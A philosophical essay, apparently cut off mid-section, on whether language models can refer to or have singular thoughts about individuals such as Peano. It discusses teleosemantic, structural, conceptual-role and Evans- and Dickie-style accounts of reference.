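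The best reply is that judges' approval often depends on the facts. Suppose a judge checks an encyclopedia and prefers the answer "Turin". The encyclopedia gives "Turin" because Peano taught there, so his teaching there partly explains why training favoured that answer. Williams similarly argues that a false answer can count against a model because it is false, even though the effect passes through human judges. This reply works well for facts that judges check, though badly for errors they share. The case also resembles the dispute about toads, because one can describe the target of selection either as the judges' approval or as the truth on which that approval usually depends.

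Even if fine-tuning gives the whole model the function of answering truthfully, it doesn't follow that any one state has the function of tracking Peano. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their blog post that a model's contents might not match human concepts at all. For instance, training might have favoured a state that tracks people who formalised parts of mathematics, because that grouping helped with prediction.

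### Functions that come from use

A chatbot is an artefact, and people usually say what an artefact is for by considering what its makers and users want from it. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that we do the same for a model's internal states. If people deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, whatever task it was trained on. The function of a state inside the chatbot is then whatever that state does to help answer them.

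Designers do not need to know about a state for it to have a function. Ancient Roman concrete is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans did not know about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so the paper argues that the minerals had the function of forming them. Similarly, a state could have the function of carrying information about Peano even if no engineer had ever noticed it. If the state failed to carry that information, it would be misrepresenting, and the chatbot would be more likely to give a wrong answer.

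The paper's main argument is that the proposal fits the aims of researchers who study a model's internal states. They want to predict the model's failures and improve it at the tasks people now give it, and its training history matters little for those purposes. The proposal also avoids the odd result about the model with lucky weights, because that model's states would acquire functions as soon as someone deployed it to answer questions.

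This view makes the content of a state depend on human purposes, which is a drawback for anyone who wants content to be independent of the people around a model. Lederman and Mahowald's case of one model built for two purposes is a problem here too, since the same activation could be about Peano in the chatbot and about word patterns in the copy that measures how probable sentences are. Still, the dependence is less direct than in Cappelen and Dever's view, because users decide only what the whole system is for and don't interpret its states one by one.

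### Structural correspondence

Another family of theories explains representation partly by how a system's states relate to one another. A map represents a region partly because the distances between its symbols mirror the distances between places. Place cells in rats work somewhat like this. Each is most active when the rat is in a certain location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. According to some models of how rats plan a route, the brain uses these relations between cells to find the shortest path.

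Language models contain structures of this sort. Researchers have found that activations for colour words partly mirror the similarities between colours, and that activations for place names partly mirror geography. A model's states might likewise mirror relations between mathematicians and cities, so that its state for Peano is related to its state for Turin in the same way that its state for Gödel is related to its state for Vienna.

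Williams warns that such correspondences are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's brain would not represent asteroids. Williams holds that a correspondence matters only if the system exploits it. This requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the relations between its states, and that its success at some task depend on how well those relations match relations in the world.

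There is some evidence of sensitivity. When models name a country's capital, they seem to do so partly by adding a particular vector to the country's vector. Researchers extracted this vector from a case where the model went from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it in other cases, where it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Adding it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism.

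Success is harder to assess because the statistics of language mirror the world too. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so a model whose states mirrored only patterns of word use would appear to mirror colours. Williams asks us to imagine that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" then fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

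Williams uses training history to decide which task a model has, and reaches much the same conclusion as Coelho Mollo and Millière. A model that has only learned to predict text has the task of producing probable words, while fine-tuning on human feedback can give it the task of producing true answers. But Williams points out that a model's task doesn't determine what its states represent. A model that only predicts text might represent the true capitals and then adjust its answer to match what a writer who is bad at geography would say.

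Williams proposes an experiment to decide between the possibilities. Researchers would alter a model's activations to match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, and separately to match the statistics of the words more closely. They would then compare the effects on the model's performance. A model trained only on prediction would be scored on whether its answers are probable, and a fine-tuned model on whether they are true. The experiment requires cases where the real relations and the word statistics differ, as they may for Australia if writers mention it with Sydney more often than with Canberra.

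An existing experiment comes close. Researchers shifted two models' activations for city names away from the cities' true coordinates, and the models became worse at saying which countries the cities were in. Williams notes that the models had been trained only to predict text, yet the researchers scored their answers for truth, and that the experiment did not compare geography with word statistics. The result is therefore only suggestive.

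Of the proposals about internal states, this one offers the best prospect of testing whether a state is about a thing and not just its name. Researchers could look for facts about Peano that popular writing tends to get wrong, such as who first discovered the axioms that bear his name, and see whether a fine-tuned model does better when its states match the facts or when they match the usual wording. However, structure alone would not determine what the states are about, because, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, several different sets of things can stand in the same relations to one another.

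### Conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question whether meaning needs a connection to things. They favour a theory on which a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. Their example is the postage stamp, which is usually a small piece of paper. We can also imagine stamps made of clear glass, or intelligent ants that used a scent as a stamp, and nobody who learns the word has considered all these cases. They conclude that the meaning depends on connections with concepts such as payment, letters and delivery.

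Most people who know that force equals mass times acceleration can't say much about what forces and masses ultimately are, but the equation still means something to them. If its meaning consists in how the three concepts are related, a model could learn it from text, because people used the concepts in producing the text and left traces of these relations in it. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from these traces to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

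On this view, we can tell what a model means only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its training data or training task. The model with lucky weights would mean as much as its trained twin, contrary to what Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude.

Conceptual role explains well how a model can know a great deal about stamps or forces, but it explains less well what a state refers to. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role, but they also say that having the right relations lets someone determine what a concept refers to. Luke, the student whose only belief about Peano is that he proved incompleteness, is a counterexample to that second claim. The role that "Peano" plays in his thinking fits Gödel, but his belief is still about Peano, and it is false. Piantadosi and Hill could consistently say that Luke's concept has a meaning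 even if its role doesn't fix its reference, but that would leave the question about reference open.

Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that relations between representations may be enough for words such as "and", which do not stand for things. For everything else, they think such relations only lead from one representation to another, just as the entries in Harnad's dictionary lead only to other entries.

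### More than a hook

Coelho Mollo and Millière sometimes describe reference as how representations "hook onto" things in the world. Rhee calls this way of thinking "referential atomism" and objects that it makes reference too thin, because it suggests a line running from a single expression to a single object. In conversation, people judge whether someone is referring to Peano by what they do next, such as answering questions about him, accepting corrections and returning to him later without confusing him with someone else.

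Rhee uses the term "referential profile" for the structure that a bare chain of uses leaves out. A person's profile includes memories and perceptions as well as descriptions, inferences and habits of correction, which together lead to one thing or topic. A language model has no memories of Peano and has never seen anyone, so any profile it has must come from language. Rhee therefore calls reference in models derivative and does not think models refer as people do.

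Such a profile would be spread across many weights, so a model may have no single activation for Peano like the one in the invented example. Its pattern for Peano may instead overlap with its patterns for other logicians and vary with the topic. Rhee also denies that relations among states compete with a connection to the world, arguing that a system that learns from text can use any such connection only through those relations.

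But something must still connect a profile to the person it is about. A model's profile for "Peano" might consist mostly of claims that are true of Gödel, and the amount of detail would not show which man it was about. Rhee says the connection comes from human practice, passed on through language. This leaves a theory such as Coelho Mollo and Millière's to determine which of the profile's causes it refers to. The idea of a profile explains how a model could keep its information about Peano together and separate from its information about others. Philosophers who accept Russell's Principle would go further and say that a thinker who cannot tell Peano from everyone else is not thinking about him.

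## The view that thinking of a thing requires being able to tell it apart

Luke cannot tell Peano from Gödel, but his word "Peano" still refers to Peano. Gareth Evans distinguished using a name from thinking about its bearer. He argued in *The Varieties of Reference* that a causal connection with a thing, however direct, is never enough by itself for a singular thought about it.

Evans defended a version of Russell's Principle, the claim that a person can think about an object only if they know which object it is. "Knowing which" is vague, since someone may know which man Peano was well enough to answer a quiz question but not well enough to pick him out in an old photograph. Evans made it more precise by requiring that the thinker be able to distinguish the object from all other things.

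### The photograph model

A photograph of one identical twin is of her and not her sister because she was the one in front of the camera, even though nobody could tell this from the picture. Evans used the name "photograph model" for the view that thoughts work the same way, so that a thought is about whatever played the right causal part in producing it.

Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, explains that Evans thought some philosophers had concluded that a causal connection is sufficient for thought by conflating two claims. Kripke had argued that the right causal history is sufficient for a name to refer. Other work, such as Kaplan's early writing on belief, suggested that some beliefs need a causal connection with their objects. Evans accepted much of both, but neither showed that a causal connection is sufficient for thought. It would be the same mistake to infer that a model has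 thoughts about Peano directly from the history of the name "Peano".

### Two steel balls

Evans tested the photograph model with a pair of examples, which Openshaw retells with a visitor called Sam. In the first, Sam goes to an exhibition where two large steel balls hang from a single point and rotate around it. He can't tell them apart. Some time later, when he believes the same things about both balls, he tries to wonder whether "that ball" is now in Warsaw. Evans thought Sam would fail, because nothing would make his thought about one ball rather than the other.

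Most people would probably agree, but a defender of the photograph model could agree too, because both balls helped to produce Sam's memory in the same way, and a photograph of the pair isn't a photograph of just one. The example supports the idea that something must single out the object of a thought, but it doesn't show that causes can't do this.

In the second example, Sam sees only one ball on his first visit. A blow to the head then destroys his memory of having been there. He returns the next day and sees a different ball, exactly like the first, rotating about the same point. Later he reminisces about "that steel ball". His memory comes from the second ball alone, so on the photograph model he is thinking about the second ball. Evans admitted that this is also the intuitive answer, but he held that Sam isn't thinking about either ball.

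This verdict is surprising because Sam seems to himself to have a thought about a particular ball, and Evans says that there is no such thought, rather than that Sam has a false belief. Putnam stressed this point in his 1983 review of Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* in the London Review of Books. Aasen, in *Thought Without Illusion*, uses the term "illusion of thought" for cases of this general kind, and observes that people normally take for granted that they are thinking what they seem to be thinking.

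Evans's reason was that Sam can do nothing to show which ball he has in mind. If someone put both balls in front of him, he couldn't recognise the one he remembered. Suppose the blow had come after the second visit and had destroyed his memory of that visit instead. Sam could have been left with exactly the same image of a ball and the same abilities. On the photograph model, he would then have been thinking about the first ball. Evans found it "quite obscure" how a difference in causes alone could change what Sam thinks, given that it need not affect his awareness at all.

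This argument is compatible with externalism, since Evans agreed that people who are alike inside can think about different things. Someone on Earth and a double on Twin Earth may each think about a place to the right. They are thinking about different places because each is disposed to walk to a different one. Their surroundings affect what they think about by affecting which things they are disposed to act on, and how. Sam's dispositions are the same on either of the two possible histories.

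Michael Devitt held that identifying an object depends on what the thinker did, not on what he can do now. Evans replied that knowing which object one is thinking about is a capacity, and that whether someone has a capacity at a given time must depend on what he can do at that time. This reply works only if thinking about a thing requires such a capacity, which Devitt denies. Sainsbury also rejects the requirement. Sam remembers the second ball and no other, so he stands in a relation to it that he stands in to nothing else. Sainsbury sees no reason why Sam must be aware of this relation and use it before he can think about the ball.

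Evans tried to explain why intuition favours the photograph model. In one of his examples, described by Grush, a man tells a receptionist he would like to register a complaint, and she replies, "Then you want to see Mr. X." The man may never have heard of Mr. X, but her remark is natural because seeing him would serve the man's purpose. Similarly, Sam's purpose is to think about whichever ball his memory came from. Other people know this, so they say he is thinking about the second ball, whether or not he can think about it.

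The example shows that such remarks are weak evidence about what someone is thinking, and the same caution applies when users say a chatbot "means" Peano. But it doesn't show that intuition is wrong about Sam, because Sam has a memory that came from the second ball, while the man at the desk may have had no previous connection with Mr X.

### What it takes to tell a thing apart

Evans described three main ways to tell an object from all others. A person can perceive it and work out where it is, recognise it, or know a fact that is true of it alone. Peano's students in Turin could have told him apart from everyone else in all three ways.

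These abilities need not be very demanding. Someone who hears a beetle eating away inside a beam can think "I shall track that down" before knowing exactly where the beetle is, because the sound lets them find it. But as Openshaw reads Evans, an ability to recognize an object must result from an earlier encounter with it. If divine intervention suddenly gave Luke the ability to pick Peano out of a crowd, this would not enable him to think about Peano.

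Evans based his account on a theory of what makes one thing different from another. An object's fundamental ground of difference is whatever distinguishes it from every other thing of its kind. For the number three, it is being third in the series of numbers. Grush's *Introduction* explains that for a chess position, it is the arrangement of the pieces on the board. For a material object at a given time, it is the object's location. The object's kind matters too, since a statue and the piece of clay it is made of are in the same place.

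Evans used "Idea" for a thinker's way of thinking about a particular object. A fundamental Idea identifies the object by its fundamental ground of difference, for example as the statue at a certain place and time. People can also think about a statue without knowing where it is, but Evans then required them to know what it would be for that statue to be the one at some particular place and time.

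He imposed this demand because of what he called the Generality Constraint. Under this constraint, someone who can think that Peano was clever must also have the conceptual resources to think that Peano was tall, or Italian, or had any other property the thinker has a concept of. The thinker must also be able to think that other people were clever. A child who had learned to say "Peano was clever", but could not wonder whether Peano was tall, would have learned only a phrase. Evans added that the thoughts about Peano must be partly explained by a single state that the thinker needs in order to have any of them.

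For a property such as being tall, Evans's reasoning goes as follows:

1. Having the concept of being tall involves knowing what would make it true that *d* is tall, where *d* is any person identified by a fundamental Idea, such as the person at a certain place and time.
2. Having an adequate Idea of Peano involves knowing what would make it true that Peano is *d*.
3. Someone who knows both of these things can work out what would make it true that Peano is tall. The same method works for any other property of people that the thinker has a concept of.

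Without the knowledge in the second step, the thinker could not connect the concept of being tall to Peano in particular. A causal connection with Peano doesn't guarantee this knowledge, so Evans concluded that it doesn't guarantee the ability to think about him either.

The reasoning depends on the notion of knowing what would make a proposition true, and Evans wrote that he was "quite unable to give a general account of this notion". Sainsbury illustrates the problem with Kripke's example of a speaker who knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist. This speaker surely knows what it would be for Feynman to be the person standing in front of him. He might even say that, if so, he would ask to attend Feynman's lectures. If such knowledge is enough, Russell's Principle excludes hardly anyone who has learned a name. If it isn't, Evans needs to say what else the speaker must know, and Sainsbury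 can't find a plausible argument for requiring more.

This is a weakness in Evans's position. He could have answered that the speaker knows only what it would be for someone called "Feynman" to be standing there, but then he would have had to explain why thinking of Feynman as the man with that name is not enough.

### Whether a model could tell Peano apart

A model cannot pick out Peano by perceiving him, because he is long dead. Recognition probably doesn't help either. A model that accepts images might put the right name to a portrait of Peano, but it has processed only pictures of him, and it is doubtful whether Evans would have counted that as encountering the man. People alive today are in much the same position, since they never met him either. A model would therefore have to rely on facts that are true of Peano alone.

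If a model had trained only on the article that misled Luke, the only thing it had that might count as discriminating knowledge would single out Gödel. A large model can output facts that together fit only Peano, but this doesn't show that it has discriminating knowledge, because statistics about words might produce the same sentences.

The Generality Constraint suggests a better test than fluency. Nearly any text generator can put the name "Peano" in front of any predicate, but Evans's constraint also requires that one state help to explain all the thoughts about Peano. In a model, this might be a pattern of activation that contributes to its answers about Peano's nationality, his students and his axioms, and that differs from the corresponding pattern for Gödel. Researchers could look for such a pattern and alter it to see whether all these answers change. Finding one would be evidence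 that the model has something with the structure of an Idea, though they would need a further argument that the Idea is of Peano.

A model with a search tool can look up facts it lacks about Peano, but it does so by using the string "Peano" to find more texts that contain it. The search can lead to facts about the right man only if the name already singles him out. The person listening to the beetle can instead follow the sound to the beetle itself.

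### "The person these texts call Peano"

It seems a model could easily satisfy Russell's Principle by identifying Peano as "the person these texts call Peano". Grush, although he defends Evans, accepts that thinking of someone as the person with a certain name would give one discriminating knowledge. Luke could easily think of Peano in this way, since Mandelkern and Linzen allow him the trivial belief that Peano is called "Peano".

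The description has to fit exactly one person. "The person called Peano" doesn't, because other people have had that surname. "The person this article calls Peano" and "the Peano whom these logic textbooks discuss" do better. A description that mentions particular texts also avoids the circularity that Kripke found in "the man most people credit with the axioms", because the thinker can rely on other people having already given the name in those texts its reference. The description would be circular only if it had to explain how the name first came to refer.

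It is less clear that a model would have such a description. To think of someone as the person these texts call Peano, a thinker needs the concepts of a text and of calling someone by a name. Luke has both concepts, but a model could process thousands of passages about Peano and continue them correctly without representing them as texts that name someone. A chatbot can output the words "the person these texts call Peano", but the corresponding description may play no part in producing its other answers about him.

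Evans had noticed the same gap in Sam's case. He assumed that it would not occur to Sam to distinguish the ball as "the one from which his current memory derives". Openshaw says that if Sam did think of the ball that way, the example would no longer be a problem for Evans. Putnam, in the London Review of Books, reports a less generous view, on which a description such as "whichever ball caused this memory" indicates how Sam might find out which ball he remembers but doesn't give him the ability to tell. One way to reconcile these readings is to say that the description would let Sam think about the second ball descriptively, though not as "that ball".

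Evans took a similar view of names that people introduce by description. In his best-known example, which Chrisley discusses in *Singular Terms and Reference*, Evans stipulates that "Julius" names whoever invented the zip. He held that the name refers to the inventor, if there was just one, but that believing that Julius was clever is the same as believing that the inventor of the zip was clever. He wrote that we do not produce new thoughts by a "stroke of the pen". If Evans is right, a model that identified Peano only as the person these texts call "Peano" would have a descriptive thought. If the texts had used the name for Dedekind, the same thought would have been about Dedekind.

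A thinker can have a description that fits exactly one person and still have no singular thought about that person. In *Singular Thought*, García-Carpintero (2014) discusses Ralph, who concludes from general knowledge that there are spies and that one of them must be the shortest. "The shortest spy" fits one person, but the FBI would have no reason to interview Ralph, because he has nobody in particular in mind.

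García-Carpintero nevertheless argues that a description can sometimes support a singular thought. The word "I" refers to whoever utters it, but someone who says "I am hungry" isn't claiming that whoever is speaking is hungry. The rule describes the speaker and so determines whom the thought is about, without being part of what the speaker thinks. Perhaps "the person these texts call Peano" could select Peano in the same way, but this account would need to explain why "the shortest spy" doesn't also let Ralph have a singular thought about that spy. Evans also allowed some singular thoughts that use descriptions such as "the Russian I met yesterday", but only where the thinker has information that came from the person described.

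The easily obtained description may therefore be enough for the model to tell Peano apart from other people, if the model has it and it fits only one person. But on Evans's own view of names like "Julius", the description alone would not give the model a singular thought about Peano.

### Ignorance and identifying knowledge

Critics of Evans think he underestimated what ignorant speakers can do. In an early paper, he imagined someone who overhears a pub conversation about a certain Louis and asks, "What did Louis do then?" Suppose the others are discussing Louis XIII. Evans warned against assuming that the newcomer has asked about a particular man, however obvious this seems at first, because the newcomer isn't prepared to say or do anything that relates him to that king rather than to another.

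Sainsbury replies that the newcomer already has a special relation to Louis XIII, because he picked up the name from people who were using it for that king and he means to use it as they do. He needn't know that Louis was a king. Someone can think about a person without knowing even the most important fact about them. A detective, for example, may learn that a murdered woman's husband is called Harry and think about Harry for weeks without knowing that Harry killed her.

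Evans defends his view by distinguishing saying from thinking. This distinction is most convincing for mouthpieces, who don't understand the sentences they utter. But the newcomer in the pub understands his own question and wants to know the answer, so it seems strange to say he isn't thinking about the man he is asking about.

Tyler Burge goes further and doubts that thinking about a particular thing requires identifying knowledge. Citing Kripke and Keith Donnellan, he argues that people can think about someone through a proper name without knowing any fact that distinguishes that person from others. Grush objects that Burge moves from the reference of words to the objects of thoughts, a step Evans had carefully questioned. If thinking "through a proper name" means thinking of someone as the bearer of the name, the thinker does know something that distinguishes that person. If it means only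 repeating the name silently, it may not be thinking about anyone, because a person could silently repeat a foreign sentence without understanding it.

Donnellan's best-known example is also less damaging to Evans than it seems. A guest at a party sees a woman drinking water from a martini glass and says something about "the man drinking a martini". The description is wrong, but the guest is plainly thinking about her. Grush replies that the guest can see where she is, and that being able to locate someone counts as discriminating knowledge.

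This reply handles the party example but not the Peano example, since nobody can now locate Peano. There also seems to be a third way of thinking through a name, besides the two Grush describes. Unlike someone repeating a foreign sentence, Luke understands "Peano" as a name and intends to use it for the man in the article. He can do this without describing Peano to himself as the bearer of a name. So Grush shows that Kripke's and Donnellan's examples don't refute Russell's Principle, but doesn't show that Burge is wrong to doubt it. Grush explicitly leaves open whether Evans's theory is correct.

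### Mirrors and eagles

Evans's account also has trouble with perception, where telling things apart should be easiest. Openshaw imagines that you walk into a restaurant, look to your left and see a waiter clearing a table. You wonder whether he is clearing it for someone else. Then you glance to your right and realise that you were looking into a mirror and the waiter is on your right. On Openshaw's reading, Evans must say that you had no thought about the waiter when you came in, because there was no waiter where you would have gone to speak to him. Openshaw finds this implausible, and so would most people.

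John Campbell had raised a similar problem, in which an angled mirror makes one tomato appear to be exactly where an identical tomato really is. Grush answers that Evans required only that people be able to discover an object's location, not that they see it correctly straight away. The diner in the restaurant can discover the waiter's location with one glance to the right. This seems a good answer to Openshaw's example. It would be less convincing if the restaurant had so many mirrors that the diner couldn't find the waiter at all, because the diner would still seem to be wondering about him.

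Putnam raised a related objection in the London Review of Books. Suppose someone remembers thinking that an eagle flew by very fast, but can't remember in which direction he was looking. Putnam argued that on Evans's view this person had no thought about the eagle, because he had never acquired the ability to locate it. John McDowell, who had edited Evans's book, replied that a person who is completely lost can still locate a bird as "up there", though we can make sense of this ability only because people usually know roughly where they are. Putnam thought it desperate to credit someone with an ability that lasted only an instant. McDowell's reply is more convincing, since someone who watches a bird fly past can usually point to it at the time, even if he later forgets which way he was facing.

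### The sheep across the valley

Memory raises a different difficulty, because almost everything has possible look-alikes. Evans imagined a man watching a flock on a mountainside when one of the sheep coughs. It looks different enough from the rest of the flock for him to pick it out later, but he couldn't tell it apart from another sheep across the valley. If thinking about the first sheep required being able to tell it by its appearance from every other sheep in the world, he could not think about it once he had looked away.

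Evans replied that recognition only has to work within an area of search. The man wouldn't consider sheep on the far side of the valley. If someone showed him the look-alike and told him where it had been, he could reject it because his sheep couldn't have got there. So he can tell the two apart by combining appearance with location.

Openshaw objects that Evans makes the size of this area depend on the man's own estimate of how far the sheep could have moved. If the sheep has wandered much further than he would have guessed, he would look for it in the wrong place, yet he could surely still remember it and wonder how it was.

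Things can also change until nobody would recognise them. Evans wanted to allow that the man could still think about his sheep after such a change, because he would have recognised it beforehand. Openshaw points out that this is in tension with Evans's verdict on the steel balls. Evans judged that case by what Sam could do at the time of the thought and gave no weight to his past encounter with the second ball. If the man can think about a sheep he could no longer recognise, it is hard to see why Sam can't think about the ball he remembers.

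According to Openshaw, Evans's account is strict because Evans assumes that anyone who grasps two thoughts must be able to tell whether they are the same. Openshaw cites a case from John Hawthorne and David Manley that casts doubt on this assumption. A bilingual speaker learns "warm" from one tribe and "chaud" from another, and the two words apply to very slightly different ranges of things. The speaker could use both words competently without ever noticing the difference.

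The sheep case shows that even Evans didn't require a thinker to rule out every look-alike by the same means. A language model might be able to distinguish Peano from Gödel, Dedekind and everyone else its training text discusses, but have no information about another Giuseppe Peano who never appeared in print. If the distant sheep doesn't prevent the man from thinking about the one that coughed, the unknown Peano shouldn't prevent the model from thinking about the mathematician. Evans would still have required the model to have some way to reject the other Peano if he came up. A model that had stored where and when the mathematician lived could do this on much the same grounds as the man on the mountainside could reject the distant sheep.

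## Weaker requirements on knowledge, and views that drop them

Even if Evans's requirement is too strong, a weaker one might explain why only some causal connections support thought about a thing. Whoever printed the article that misled Luke is among the causes of his belief about Peano, but Luke isn't thinking about the printer.

Imogen Dickie's book *Fixing Reference* (2015) tries to explain what a belief is about by looking at what justifies it. As Pepp explains in *Is Dickie's Account of Aboutness-Fixing Explanatory?*, philosophers have usually proposed a causal or descriptive relation between thinkers and things, then revised the proposal when they met a counterexample. Dickie hopes to break this cycle by first asking what any relation must do to make beliefs be about a thing.

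### Aboutness, truth and luck

Dickie starts from two principles that most philosophers would accept:

1. A belief that something is Italian is true if and only if the thing it is about is Italian. The same goes for any other property.
2. If a belief is justified, the believer will be unlucky if it is not true.

Suppose a historian has a justified belief about Peano, that he taught in Turin. By the first principle, the belief is true only if Peano taught in Turin. By the second, the historian is unlucky if Peano didn't teach there. So a justified belief about a thing fails to match that thing only through bad luck.

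Dickie also argues for the converse, that beliefs are about a thing if the way they are justified would make the believer unlucky to get that thing's properties wrong, and not merely lucky to get them right. Dickie calls this condition cognitive focus. It applies to a whole group of beliefs that the thinker treats as being about one thing, and each group has a preferred source that overrides the others.

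Pepp illustrates this with a blue cup on a desk. Someone looking at it believes "that is blue", "that is shiny" and "that is cylindrical", and will trust their eyes over a person who says otherwise, unless they have reason to doubt what they see. Dickie thinks that such beliefs have some justification because they serve the mind's basic need to think about things outside itself. Corazza, in a review also titled *Fixing Reference*, compares this need to a cat's need for food, which guides its behavior even though it has no concept of food. Dickie also makes the empirical claim that beliefs formed by looking at an object usually match it. The person at the desk would therefore be unlucky if the cup weren't blue, and it follows that the beliefs are about the cup. The lamp that lights the cup also causes these beliefs, but they would match the lamp only by luck.

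This is a promising way to choose among causes. Openshaw notes in *Does singular thought have an epistemic essence?* that it may also explain how someone can think about a statue and not the lump of clay it is made of. It might help with the oxygen problem too, although Dickie's theory is about ordinary objects, not substances. The beliefs people form by looking at lakes and rain, such as that the stuff is liquid and puts out fires, are true of H₂O but not of oxygen.

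### Geraint the Blue Bard

For more than a hundred years, scholars used the name "Geraint the Blue Bard" for the unidentified author of some songs in medieval Welsh. They thought he lived in the ninth century, and rival groups collected evidence that he was an apothecary, a minor aristocrat or a priest. In 1956 it emerged that Edward Williams, a nineteenth-century forger, had written the songs.

In *Descriptive names*, Dickie concludes that the scholars' beliefs were about nobody, even though the forger, Edward Williams, fits the description "whoever wrote the songs" and the causal chain that led to their beliefs began with him. The scholars drew their conclusions from the songs' medieval language and themes, and it would have taken spectacular luck for those conclusions to fit a forger. It is more natural to say that there was no Geraint than to insist that the scholars had false beliefs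 about Williams.

Dickie contrasts this with "Tremulous Hand", a name for an unknown person who wrote about 50,000 notes in manuscripts in the thirteenth century. Scholars recognise the notes by their shaky, left-leaning handwriting. Everything they know about this person comes from the notes, but inferences from the notes are likely to be right. Dickie therefore thinks scholars can have singular thoughts about Tremulous Hand, whereas Evans held that a name introduced by description, such as "Julius", gives us only descriptive thoughts. Dickie allows that the focus here differs from the focus in perception, much as a radio telescope differs from an optical one. An optical telescope has to be focused on an object to produce its signal, while a radio telescope produces a noisy signal that astronomers must process before it gives accurate information about anything.

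Luke's one substantive belief about Peano is as wrong as anything the scholars believed about Geraint, so error alone doesn't explain the difference between the cases. The relevant difference is how well each would do if they kept learning in the same way. According to Corazza, Dickie holds that testimony justifies the beliefs people express with ordinary names. Testimony that uses "Peano" for Peano is usually right about him, so Luke was unlucky with his article. The scholars weren't unlucky, because their method could hardly have led them to the truth about a forger.

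To qualify, a model would need a group of linked states, in place of beliefs, and a source that tends to make those states match Peano. Training on text by people who knew about Peano looks like a suitable source, but training on pre-1956 scholarship about Geraint would not be one.

The range of questions matters too. In another of Dickie's cases, which Openshaw retells, two people read the same material about Nicolas Bourbaki, a name under which a changing group of mathematicians published jointly. Neither knows that Bourbaki is a group. One is a mathematician who cares only about the proofs, and most of what she believes is true of the group. The other is a biographer who has concluded that Bourbaki was born in Lyons in 1910 and married seven times. Dickie and Openshaw agree that the mathematician's beliefs are about the group, while the biographer's are about nothing.

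A chatbot will answer questions about nearly any part of a person's life. If it were accurate about Peano's axioms but made up details of his childhood, friendships and travels, it would resemble the biographer. On this view, training it to admit ignorance could bring it closer to having thoughts about Peano without teaching it anything new about him. This is odd, because we would normally say that a gossip who invents stories about a neighbour is still thinking about the neighbour. Dickie could reply that the gossip also sees the neighbour every day, but that reply doesn't work for someone who gossips about Peano.

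### Whether the account explains anything

Some critics suspect that the argument about the cup assumes its conclusion. Whether a way of forming beliefs tends to produce true ones depends on what the beliefs are about, so the fact that these beliefs match the cup seems to help justify them only if we already assume they are about the cup. Pepp thinks the argument survives this worry, because we can ask, without assuming the beliefs are about the cup, what would justify them if they were, and whether that would rule out situations in which the cup is some other colour or shape.

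Pepp objects that a sound argument need not be an explanation. If there is a set whose only member is Socrates, then Socrates exists, but the set doesn't explain his existence in any interesting sense. Similarly, Dickie may have shown that beliefs formed by seeing a cup are always about the cup without showing that seeing the cup is what makes them about it. A descriptivist could accept every step of Dickie's argument and still say that the beliefs are about the cup because it fits a description such as "the thing I am seeing". Pepp credits Dickie with a more modest achievement, a way of defending a theory of aboutness from general principles instead of answering counterexamples one by one.

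Dickie had told two earlier critics, Thomas Hofweber and Dilip Ninan, that the project was to clarify the connections between aboutness, justification and truth, not to reduce any of them to the others. Pepp replies that one can ask for an explanation without asking for a reduction. This seems right, and it matters for language models because philosophers have tested Dickie's condition on cases that involve people. If we don't know why the condition goes together with aboutness in people, we can't be confident that it would in a machine.

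### Beliefs that could not easily have been wrong

Openshaw keeps Dickie's central idea and uses it to defend Russell's Principle, treating "knowing which" as a kind of reliability. The proposal borrows from a theory that someone knows a thing only if they could not easily have believed it falsely. Suppose Henry is looking at a real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts. He could easily have been looking at a fake, so he doesn't know that he is looking at a barn. If the nearest fake were hundreds of miles away, it wouldn't prevent him from knowing.

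Openshaw uses "singular representation" for a mental structure that stores beliefs about one particular thing. For such a structure to be about Peano, the thinker must have sources of belief that are reliable about him. A source is reliable about Peano if, for a suitable range of properties, a belief the thinker used it to form that Peano had the property could not easily have been false of him. The range depends on the kind of source and on what the thinker is inclined to form beliefs about. Some of the thinker's beliefs can be false. Openshaw doesn't say how many, and points out that theories of knowledge also leave open exactly how far away the fake barns must be.

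This requirement gives more intuitive results than Evans's in the cases that troubled him. The diner who sees a waiter in a mirror is wrong about where the waiter is but right about enough other things to be thinking about him. The sheep across the valley is like a distant fake barn, so the man on the mountainside doesn't need to be able to rule it out.

Openshaw also thinks that Sam, who saw two identical steel balls on different days and forgot the first visit, can later think about the second ball. Everything Sam believes about the second ball may also be true of the first, so matching alone can't determine which ball he is thinking about. But his memory comes only from the second. If the first ball had been scratched since his first visit, his beliefs would have been the same, but false of that ball. Openshaw gives the same kind of answer to a similar worry about exact copies of our surroundings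 in some remote part of the universe.

Someone in a drugged stupor might see a cup and have no inclination to form any beliefs about it. The range of properties would then be empty, so the person would trivially meet the proposal's condition. Openshaw therefore adds a minimum requirement for each kind of source. In perception, for instance, the thinker must at least be disposed to form beliefs about where the thing is.

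A thinker can meet the condition without knowing it. In one of Openshaw's examples, Lauren is choosing between two bathroom tiles in very similar deep blues. A friend keeps rearranging the samples and asking her to pick out one or the other. She is right every time, but her friend never tells her so, and she suspects that she is mixing them up. Openshaw thinks she can still remember one tile in particular and judge that it was prettier. By the same reasoning, a model that can't report how it distinguishes Peano from Gödel might still be able to think about Peano.

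To meet this condition, a model would have to be right about Peano for reasons connected with him. It could easily have been wrong if it called him Italian only because it called everyone with a surname ending in "o" Italian, but not if it did so because many independent biographies describe him as Italian. Openshaw offers the condition as necessary for singular thought, not as sufficient, so a model that met it might still have no singular thought about Peano.

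### Mental files

In *Singular Thought: in Defence of Acquaintance* (2009), François Recanati holds that having a singular thought about a thing means using a mental file on it. A file stores information that the thinker gains through some relation to the thing, such as seeing it, holding it or hearing other people talk about it. Some files are temporary. When you look away from a mountain, the file based on seeing it closes and its contents pass to other files. Others can stay open for years and take in information from any source, as a file on Mont Blanc can.

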